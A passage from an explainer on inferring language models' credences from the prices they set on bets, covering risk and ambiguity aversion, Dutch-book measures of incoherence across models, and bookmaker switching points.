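|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, with r = 0.27 | 0.69 | 39 cents | 0.69 |
| Risk neutrality, with a 20 per cent discount for unknown odds | 0.75 | 50 cents | 0.60 |
| Risk neutrality, with each bet valued at its worst probability | between 0.60 and 0.80 | 50 cents | 0.60 |
| Risk neutrality, with incoherent credences | 0.60, but 0.20 in the complement | 50 cents | 0.60 |

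Pricing a ticket with known 50/50 odds separates risk aversion from the other three explanations. Risk aversion may explain only part of the low prices. Suppose a model prices each side of an event at 40 cents and the known ticket at 45. The known ticket's price implies r = 0.13, which raises the two credences to only 0.45 each. Their sum is still 0.10 short of 1, and ambiguity aversion or incoherence would have to explain the remaining gap. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) provides data for a similar comparison in people, whose stakes on urns with known and partly known odds serve as approximate prices.

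A model that prices the known ticket at 50 cents could still be risk averse in the bets, because it may be risk neutral only when a prompt gives it a probability to multiply. Pricing events of different likelihoods could help detect this. With r = 0.24, the two prices add up to 80 cents at a credence of 0.5 but 92 cents at a credence of 0.9. With a constant 20 per cent discount for unknown odds, they add up to 80 cents in both cases. But the discount might also shrink as an event becomes nearly certain, so this comparison would only be suggestive.

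### How coherent are a model's probabilities?

The known ticket can't distinguish ambiguity aversion from incoherent credences, since a risk-neutral model would price it at 50 cents in either case. Asking for the probabilities of the event and its complement in separate conversations helps. If the model states 0.75 and 0.25 but offers 60 and 20 cents, incoherence becomes a less likely explanation.

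Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how incoherent such statements are. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose a model states probabilities of 0.40 for an event and 0.40 for its complement, and someone can bet at those prices. Half a $1 ticket on each side costs 40 cents in total and always pays 50 cents, a guaranteed profit of 10 cents per dollar of tickets. For any such pair, the guaranteed profit per dollar is half the distance between the sum of the two probabilities and 1.

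Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 60 days of returns for a stock. In separate sessions, the models gave probabilities for 14 events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. The researchers then calculated the largest profit that bets on any combination of these events could guarantee. This profit, averaged across 100 cases, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

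These figures bound how much incoherence could distort the complementary prices. Since the 14 events include complementary pairs, the stated probabilities for any pair can sum to at most twice the profit above or below 1. This bound averages about 0.004 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.40 for Mistral. If the models priced bets by their stated probabilities, incoherence could explain prices of 40 cents on both bets in a pair from Mistral but not from GPT-OSS-120B. Incoherence can also push the sum above 1, which would make a risk-averse model look less cautious than it is.

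Sampling more answers may not help much. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95 per cent of the time, so its incoherence was mostly not noise. The prompt mattered more, as some irrelevant remarks, such as a user's uninformed guess of 70 per cent, raised the profit considerably, in the worst case about tenfold. Even a profit of 0.02 would have a modest effect on the estimate of r, because a risk-neutral model could then price both sides at 48 cents and the researcher would infer an r of 0.06.

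Asking GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its complement together reduced the incoherence, and asking about all 14 events together nearly eliminated it. But a model asked to price both tickets together might set the second price at $1 minus the first, which would hide any risk or ambiguity aversion. It is safer to ask for the prices separately, and for the probabilities both separately and together.

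These results cover only stock returns, and Andrews and Sarkar note that coherent answers don't necessarily reflect a model's true beliefs. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) also tested whether probabilities for an event and its complement add up to 1 and whether other rules of probability hold. They concluded that GPT-5 reasoned more coherently than untrained people.

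### Why bookmaker bets are less exposed

A sure price compares a bet with unknown odds to money that carries no uncertainty, so ambiguity aversion lowers it directly. In the bookmaker task, both options are bets with unknown odds. If the model multiplies the value of each bet by the same discount k, it switches sides when

k × π × (1/h)^(1−r) = k × (1−π) × (1/(1−h))^(1−r),

where h is the house probability. The discount cancels, which leaves the usual bookmaker formula.

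With the power function, we can even predict the switching point from the two sure prices:

h = c/(c + c′).

For prices of 60 and 20 cents, the switching point h is 0.75 under all four explanations in the table. Combining h with an r fitted to lotteries gives correct credences of 0.69 for the risk-averse model and 0.75 for the model that discounts unknown odds by 20 per cent. The sure price put the second model's credence too low, at 0.60. For the model that uses the worst probability, 0.75 is within its range but above the midpoint of 0.70. No single credence is correct for the incoherent model.

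The cancellation fails if the model discounts the two sides differently. For example, a risk-neutral model with a credence of 0.50 might discount bets on an event by 10 per cent and bets against it by 30 per cent. It would then switch at 0.56, which the researcher would mistake for its credence. The students in the bingo-cage experiment may have had a similar preference for betting on orange. Swapping the descriptions, so that the bet against the event becomes a bet on its complement, would show whether a model's switching point depends on the wording.

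A researcher can't tell from bookmaker bets alone which of the four explanations is right, since all four lead to the same switch, so it is worth collecting the two sure prices too. If the prices predict a switch at 0.75 but the model switches at 0.60, no single set of preferences under the power function fits both its prices and its bets, and the researcher shouldn't use a joint fit that assumes one does.
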